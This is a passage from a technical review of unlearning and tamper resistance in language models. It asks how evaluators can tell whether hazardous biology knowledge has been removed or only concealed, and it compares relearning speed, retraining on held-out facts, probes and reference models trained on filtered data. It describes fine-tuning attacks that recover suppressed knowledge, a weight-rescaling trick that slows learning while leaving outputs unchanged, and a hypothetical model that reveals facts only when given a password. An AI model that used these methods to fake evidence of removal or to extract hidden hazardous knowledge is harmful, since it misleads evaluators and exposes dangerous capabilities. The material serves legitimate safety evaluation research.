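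They also tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack. For one of them, Booster, harmfulness after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every configuration of both defences. Resistance to one attack was again weak evidence of resistance to a stronger one.

### The same outputs, a different learning speed

These failures leave open whether a better version of TAR could serve as evidence of removal. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the speed of recovery and the presence of information can vary separately, so even very slow recovery under fine-tuning would not establish that little knowledge remained.

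A hypothetical model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the idea. Its output is a × b × x, so it gives the same outputs with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 4 and b = 0.25. Fine-tuning, however, changes a and b separately. For small steps, the product changes at a rate proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second. The model therefore starts learning about eight times as fast with the second pair, although no test of its outputs before fine-tuning could distinguish the two.

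Some pairs of weight groups in a language model also affect its output only through their product, so a developer or an attacker can scale one up and the other down without changing the output. Rosati and colleagues did this to two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. They then fine-tuned both on 1,173 WMDP biology questions and tested them on another 100.

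| Model | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling made the unfiltered model slower to fine-tune than the filtered one but removed none of its knowledge. Anyone ranking the two by recovery time would have concluded that the model trained on the hazardous material knew less of it. The unfiltered model had not undergone unlearning, so its 225 updates measure only how slowly fine-tuning raised its score.

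This limits any guarantee based on information alone. Suppose a developer promises that recovery will take at least 200 updates because unlearning left a certain amount of mutual information. Rescaling does not change the mutual information, so the promise must also hold for every rescaled version of the model. The developer can therefore promise no more updates than recovery takes in the fastest-recovering version an attacker can reach.

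### Zero information and one-step recovery

Rosati and colleagues then construct a model that contains no information about the answer and still reaches a perfect score after one update. Its input x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer y always equals x. The model has one weight, a, and outputs a × x.

At release a = 0, so the output is 0 for every question. Neither the output nor the weight reveals anything about y, and the mutual information is zero. The attacker fine-tunes on a single example, using the squared-error loss

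½(ax − y)² = ½(ax − x)² = ½(a − 1)²

The last step holds because x² is always 1. The slope of this loss at a = 0 is −1, so a gradient step of size 1 moves the weight from 0 to 1. The model now outputs x, which is the right answer to every question.

The missing information came from the attacker's example. The model already received x in a convenient form and only needed to learn how to use it. Similarly, a language model with general knowledge of biology might improve quickly on a WMDP-style test of hazardous biology because the fine-tuning text teaches it facts that fit easily with what it has already learned.

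A small extension shows how readily unlearning itself could produce either outcome. If the output is a × b × x, then a = 0, b = 1 and a = 0, b = 0 both give an output of zero and contain no information about the answer. Gradient descent reaches a perfect score in one update from the first pair, but it never moves from the second because the slope is zero for both weights. An objective that only requires zero output is satisfied equally by both pairs. Even the second pair would not be secure, because an attacker who can edit the weights could escape from it by changing b by hand.

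### Full information without a head start

The reverse can also happen. In another of Rosati and colleagues' examples, the model has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0 and is also the model's output. Training includes one sensitive example, whose answer Y is +1 or −1, and many harmless examples, whose answer is 0. Every update moves θ a fixed fraction of the way toward the current example's answer.

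Suppose that fraction is a tenth. The sensitive example moves θ from 0 to 0.1 × Y, and each later harmless example shrinks it by a tenth. After 50 of them, θ is about 0.0005 × Y. The output is practically zero, but its sign still gives the answer with certainty, so the weights still hold the whole bit of information.

Comparing relearning speeds would give an evaluator almost no evidence that the model still stores the answer, even though the answer can be read from the sign of θ. With the same step size for every model, fine-tuning on the sensitive example takes 19 updates to reduce the squared-error loss to 0.01, the same number as for a model that never saw the example and has θ exactly 0. A model that saw the example at the very end of training takes 18. This case depends on storing the weight precisely, because rounding it to two decimal places would erase the answer.

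Rosati and colleagues found something similar in BERT-Tiny, a real network with only two layers. They trained it to sort news articles into four topics, then made it unlearn two of them. Accuracy on those two fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The unlearned model needed an average of 252 updates to relearn them, while a copy of the pretrained network that had never trained on the task, and so had nothing to recover, needed 75.

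In one run they rescaled the unlearned model's weights without changing its outputs or hidden states, and relearning then took 25 updates instead of 280. The same stored information therefore looked well hidden or barely hidden depending on the scale of the weights. The comparison with the 75 updates is imperfect because the control model had not learned the two retained topics either.

### How far these results reach

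The mathematical examples show that recovery can be slow when the knowledge is still present and fast when it was absent, so recovery speed does not prove whether a model had the knowledge. The examples do not establish how often this happens in practice, and the experiments with language models are limited.

The 6.9-billion-parameter comparison used three seeds, one form of gradient descent and a single training length of 293 updates. Rosati and colleagues recorded accuracy only every 25 updates, so the original difference between the filtered model (150 updates) and the unfiltered one (125) is a single recording interval. The slowdown in the rescaled unfiltered model is better supported, because that model took 225 to 250 updates in every run, while the filtered one took 150 to 175. Each final score is based on 100 held-out questions and has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points.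 The other experiments used much smaller models, and none tested a language model that its developers had hardened against fine-tuning.

Rosati and colleagues go further and suggest that filtering training data may give little or no resistance to fine-tuning once the scale of the weights is taken into account. Their data do not establish this, because they sped up fine-tuning for the filtered model but left the unfiltered model in its original form. By their own argument, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each, and the unfiltered model might have become faster too.

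The results do not undermine RTT either, which tests independent facts and does not depend on speed. In the one-weight example, a single rule determines every answer, so training on one example is enough to recover the rest. If instead each of 100 unrelated facts had its own weight, all set to zero, fine-tuning on 50 of the facts would leave the other 50 weights at zero, and the model would still be guessing on those facts. Accuracy above chance on the untrained facts is therefore still evidence that the model retained knowledge of them, however many updates it takes to appear.

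A failed RTT attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one, and training against fine-tuning makes it harder still. Roger warned that if such training ever succeeded, a developer might make a model that gives hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password. The facts would still be in the weights, but someone without the password might fail to extract them by any means, including RTT, and conclude that they were gone. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial real-world version of this, in which tamper-resistance training helped a model keep withholding answers that it demonstrably still had.

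## Comparison with models that never learned the material

Any capable language model can learn virology by fine-tuning on virology papers, so a hardened model's improvement after such fine-tuning does not by itself show that the knowledge was concealed. Running the same attack on a comparable model whose training left out the target material helps separate recovered knowledge from new learning. If the hardened model gains much more, new learning alone cannot easily explain the difference.

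*Lost but not erased* (2026) applied this idea to speech models that had switched from one language to another. The researchers counted the training steps each model needed to reach a set accuracy in the first language, and took faster learning than in comparison models as a sign of a leftover trace. They then swapped layers between models to find where the advantage came from.

### Building a reference

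Training a reference model that never learned the material takes fairly little compute when a developer added the facts by fine-tuning. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught nine small language models two groups of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. They then repeated the training from the same starting models without the facts to be forgotten.

Training varies from run to run, so even retraining without the material does not produce a unique reference model. Rebuilding the reference shifted the loss on one fact in ten by more than 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. An unlearned model that differs from a single reference by less than that may be as close to it as a second reference would be.

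Yang and Yeung also examined the common shortcut of accepting an unlearned model if its predictions match the reference on the wordings used in training. On new wordings of the facts they were meant to forget, models that passed this check had a loss 2.82 nats below the level expected of a model that had never learned those facts, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher. These models had kept much of the knowledge, so the comparison should use wordings that played no part in unlearning.

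Leaving knowledge out of pretraining takes far more work and compute than unlearning it, because someone has to find the relevant documents and then train a whole model without them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for hazardous biology with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They used a language model to extract key terms from the biology texts that accompany WMDP. Their strictest filter removed documents containing at least two of these terms, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They trained the filtered models on 550 billion tokens, the same number as an unfiltered model of the same design.

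Filters make two kinds of error, which bias the comparison in opposite directions. If the filter misses hazardous text, the reference model learns some of the material in training and relearns it quickly, so a hardened model appears to have lost more knowledge than it has. If the filter also removes harmless biology, the reference model has more to learn, and a hardened model that kept the harmless biology may seem to retain hidden hazardous knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of the *Deep Ignorance* classifier at 44%, which would mean that more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

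Text that a filter misses can matter more than its volume suggests. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. To match the filtered model's performance on medical text, an unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the training computation when they removed whole documents, and only about 1/7,000 when they removed individual medical tokens, including those in otherwise harmless documents. A reference model built by filtering documents has therefore probably learned more about the subject than the name "never-trained" implies.

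### A hardened model beside a filtered one

O'Brien and colleagues also trained two defended models for comparison, one with circuit breaking (called representation rerouting in the eleven-attack study) and one with both circuit breaking and LAT. This let them run the same attacks on a hardened model and on one trained on almost none of the material.

Models pretrained on data filtered to exclude the material resisted fine-tuning on text related to biological threats more than ten times as long as models protected by existing defences applied after pretraining. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. This result fits the idea that the defended models still had the knowledge, but the speed of recovery is weak evidence. Rosati and colleagues later removed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models by rescaling weights in a way that left the outputs unchanged.

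Fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, so the articles had evidently taught them nothing useful for the test. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same training, with or without LAT, so the recovered knowledge must have been in the defended models' weights. Rescaling is a less plausible explanation here, because the filtered models did not improve at all. This is probably the most direct evidence that a model hardened with LAT had concealed knowledge.

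Comparison with the filtered models also showed that one attack was misleading. Optimized changes to hidden states were surprisingly effective at raising these models' multiple-choice scores, but did not work when the researchers scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned tricks for multiple-choice tests from the attack. Such tricks can work on WMDP, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology test. The researchers had already dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but the attack still raised scores. Without the filtered models for comparison, the same rise in an unlearned model would have looked like recovered knowledge.

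They also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models an open-book version, in which the abstract appeared before the question. The filtered models did well on this version, but the models with circuit breaking did not. A model that lacks a fact can still read it in the prompt, so failing an open-book question suggests that training has impaired the model's ability to use information about the subject. Evaluators could easily run this test on any hardened model. Here too, fine-tuning undid the impairment, and no model resisted fine-tuning combined with an open-book prompt.

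### Knowledge in weights that a developer can delete

Two other methods make unwanted knowledge collect in particular weights during pretraining so that the developer can delete it later. Unlike ordinary unlearning, they require the developer to identify the material before pretraining. The experiments are still useful here because they show how a model behaves under attack when the knowledge is plausibly gone.

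Shilov and colleagues call their method selective gradient masking, or SGTM. In each layer of a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. Wikipedia articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. On some of the other articles, the model ran with the reserved weights switched off, which trained it to work without them. The remaining text could change all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

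Each model was then fine-tuned on a mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. The SGTM model took 350 steps. A model trained without biology articles took 325, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science articles took 350. An ordinary model unlearned with RMU took only 50. Its faster recovery than the filtered models indicates that RMU concealed the knowledge, whereas the SGTM model recovered no faster than the filtered models.

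SGTM also made the model slightly worse at general text, so it might have recovered slowly because it was a weaker model overall. To check, the researchers took models trained on filtered data, stopped their training early so that their general loss matched SGTM's, and then fine-tuned them. In the later stages, the SGTM model recovered much like the model whose training data left out only biology articles. This supports the view that SGTM removes knowledge rather than concealing it, though the researchers tested only one small model and measured loss on text instead of answers to questions.

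*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) extends the idea to millions of sources. Some neurons in the model are active on every text. The others form a pool of "sinks", and each source switches on its own fixed, randomly chosen subset. A detail that occurs in only one source is easier to learn in that source's sinks, because few other texts interfere there. Once the sinks have learned it, training puts little pressure on the shared neurons to learn it too.

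The experiment compared two 1-billion-parameter models, one trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, and a reference trained on the web text alone. After the books' sinks were switched off in the first model, both models were fine-tuned on part of the books, and their loss curves on another part closely matched. Prompts optimized to elicit passages from the books also worked about as well on the reference as on the model with its sinks off. When NPO was used to unlearn the books from a standard model, however, fine-tuning reversed the effect within ten steps.

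This is how a model should behave if the shared neurons never stored the books. But switching off a sink leaves its weights in the file, and anyone who downloads the file could switch it on again. To meet the definition of removal used here, the developer has to set those weights to zero, which Ghosal and colleagues describe as an option. Because sources share neurons, this would also remove some that other sources use. In Ghosal and colleagues' Wikipedia model, each article uses 100 of the 8,000 sink neurons in a layer, so deleting one article's sinks would take an average of 1.25 neurons per layer from every other article.

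In the Wikipedia experiment, a model retrained without an article could still predict some of the facts found only in that article. Switching off the article's sinks preserved those facts and removed the ones the retrained model could not predict.

### Copying a model's outputs into a fresh network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to match the outputs of one that never learned the material removes its knowledge of that material. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference on both languages until the two gave nearly identical predictions. They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the reference.

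The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same rate. Matching the outputs of a model never trained on Korean had left usable knowledge in the bilingual model's weights. The researchers found the same pattern when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division.

Training an existing network to change its outputs can leave most of its internal mechanisms unchanged. Once its predictions match the targets, the training signal fades, even if the network still stores the forgotten fact. A new network trained to copy the old one's predictions starts without those mechanisms, so it can learn the fact only from those predictions or from training text that reveals it. If a blocked fact doesn't affect the predictions, the new network won't learn it from them.

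This suggests a practical method, which is to unlearn first and then distil the result by training a fresh network to imitate the unlearned one. Lee and colleagues distilled models that had been unlearned with gradient difference, RMU and a method that maximises the uncertainty of predictions on the forget set. The copies relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, in some cases almost as slowly as a reference model trained on filtered data. Results were weaker for RMU on arithmetic, where unlearning had left 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten problems and reduced accuracy on the retained ones to 62%.

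Training a full copy takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried shrinking the unlearned model's weights, adding noise to them, and then repairing the model by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of the reference model trained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining. Models hardened with SAM lost much of their resistance in the longer attacks. On WMDP, the damage-and-repair method slowed relearning in a 2-billion-parameter model but lowered its general-knowledge score by about 5%.

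Distillation can still pass on knowledge that is hard to see in the teacher's answers. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small teacher network to memorize random labels in three classes. They then trained a student on the teacher's full probabilities for 60% of the examples. The student classified about 50% of the remaining examples correctly, compared with about 30% for a student trained only on the correct labels. The teacher's probabilities therefore carried information about the random labels of examples the student never saw.

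The teachers in that experiment had not unlearned anything, so the leak is only a possibility for unlearned models. It still matters for hardened models because a fact can leave faint traces in the output probabilities even when the top answer is wrong. A distilled copy might serve as a makeshift reference where retraining is too expensive, but if it has inherited some of the knowledge, the copy will relearn the material too quickly and make the hardened model seem to have forgotten more than it has.

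### Slower than a model that never learned

Developers usually present slow relearning as a success. A reference model that never learned the material gives some idea of how slow relearning should be, because a model that lacks the material should learn it at about the same speed. If an unlearned model takes much longer, something must be interfering with its learning.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, produced models like this on purpose. They removed the most medical documents from a pretraining corpus, amounting to a fifth of its tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that raised the model's error on a selection of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical research papers from PubMed an attacker had to train each model on to match the loss of a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The attacker used whichever settings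 worked fastest on each model. The results below are for models with about 1 billion parameters.

| Training | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.00 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.47 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

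Document filtering was imperfect, so part of the difference could come from medical knowledge that the filtered model still learned but suppression erased. But token filtering removes more of that knowledge and only about doubled the fine-tuning needed, so most of the twentyfold increase looks like obstruction.

The suppressed model also started with a higher medical loss, but a higher starting loss does not guarantee a slower recovery. In tests on smaller models, Glarou and Jaggi compared sharing the optimizer's running statistics between ordinary training and suppression with keeping them separate. At 224 million parameters, the medical loss rose by 25.2 with shared statistics and by 8.1 with separate ones, yet the model trained with shared statistics needed less fine-tuning to recover.

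Slow relearning does not show that the suppressed model holds less information than the filtered one. Ordinary filtering leaves the removed documents out of training, whereas suppression trains the model on some of them to make their words less likely. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, the weights of a model trained to avoid a particular fact still depend on what the fact was. Glarou and Jaggi did not examine hidden states, and they leave open whether the models differ in what knowledge remains or in how it is organized.

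The protection was small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of the model's pretraining. The advantage over token filtering also disappeared on medical questions by the end of a longer attack, although it had been large on PubMed text. Each result comes from a single pretraining run.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found a related effect in networks trained on an artificial grammar. The longer a network trained without certain rules, the less probable it made them and the more training steps it needed to produce them again. Relearning time therefore partly reflected how long the rules had been suppressed. The paper compared these networks with one that started from random weights and had to learn the entire grammar. A better comparison for judging removal would be a network that had learned all of the grammar except the deleted rules.

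### Reading a hardened model's results

Relearning speed is more informative alongside probes and RTT, which retrains a model on some forgotten facts and tests it on independent ones. The table below combines all three. A probe or RTT result counts as positive only if the hardened model scores clearly higher than the reference model on the same test.

| Relearning speed | Positive probe or RTT result | Null results from both |
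|---|---|---|
| Faster than the reference | Concealment | Probably concealment that both tests missed, unless the model learns every subject faster |
| Equal to the reference | Concealment, perhaps with obstruction cancelling the head start | The result expected from removal, but also from concealment that nobody has broken |
| Slower than the reference | Concealment and obstruction together | Obstruction, with an unknown amount of knowledge behind it |

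The bottom row is the easiest to misread, so the next table illustrates it with an example that uses invented numbers. The twin in the second row went through the same unlearning as the hardened model, but without a simulated attacker. Each V score comes from 400 four-option questions.

| Model (invented numbers) | Updates to reach 50% on the test | Accuracy on T after RTT | Accuracy on V after RTT |
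|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 99% | 65% |
| Unhardened twin | 40 | 98% | 61% |
| Hardened model | 900 | 96% | 41% |
| Never-trained reference | 300 | 97% | 27% |

The hardened model still holds some of the facts, because it beats the reference model, which never saw the material, by 14 points on V, more than four times the standard error of the difference. Judged by speed alone, it would seem to know less than the reference. The original model beats the reference by 38 points, so RTT recovered 14/38, or 37%, of the knowledge that the original model gained from the material. The hardened model therefore belongs in the bottom-left cell, with both concealment and obstruction.

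The twin shows what hardening added. RTT recovered 34/38, or 89%, of the knowledge from the twin, so hardening kept RTT from recovering about half of the knowledge. It may have removed that half or concealed it more deeply. Without the twin, an evaluator might attribute the effects of ordinary unlearning to the simulated attacker. The original model shows whether the attack itself does damage. If RTT had lowered the original model's score to 45%, a low score for the hardened model could reflect that damage.

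If the hardened model had scored 28% on V, the interpretation would depend on its T score. If it scored 96% on T, the retraining worked but recovered no other facts, which would be a meaningful null result. If it scored only 45% on T, the obstruction had stopped the model from learning the facts it was shown, and the V score would be uninformative. Teaching all four models a harmless new subject would show whether the hardened model learns slowly in general or only on the forgotten topic.

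The evaluator should make the same number of attempts to find effective attack settings for each model. Settings tuned on the original model may work poorly on the hardened model, and the evaluator may mistake this for resistance. The evaluator should also choose the attacks only after the developer has frozen the model, so that they are held out.

The evaluator also has to decide how close counts as "equal". When Yang and Yeung set fixed limits on general damage and on how fully a model returned to its earlier state after relearning, their own retrained references passed all the tests in only 1 of 45 cases. They got more sensible results when they based the limits on the references' scores and the variation between retraining runs. For a hardened model, this means training several references, which multiplies the largest expense.

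### What the comparison cannot settle

Even with every control in place, a hardened model could relearn at the same speed as the reference model, show no sign of the knowledge under RTT or probing, and still conceal it. RTT could miss facts that were blocked one at a time, and a probe cannot find a fact that the prompt never brings into the hidden states. The relearning speeds might also match because hardening slows relearning by as much as the concealed knowledge speeds it up.

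The table also treats the forget set as a single unit, so a model that had lost some facts and concealed others could fall into any cell. Scoring each fact separately over several training runs would help if there are enough questions about each one.

Most released models have no suitable reference model, because outsiders do not know the full training data and could not afford to repeat the training. The *Deep Ignorance* models are public, so researchers can apply new hardening methods to the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered ones. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to train, and Glarou and Jaggi list it as a comparison still to be made. Neither study can therefore show whether a model hardened with TAR resists fine-tuning more than one that never learned the material.
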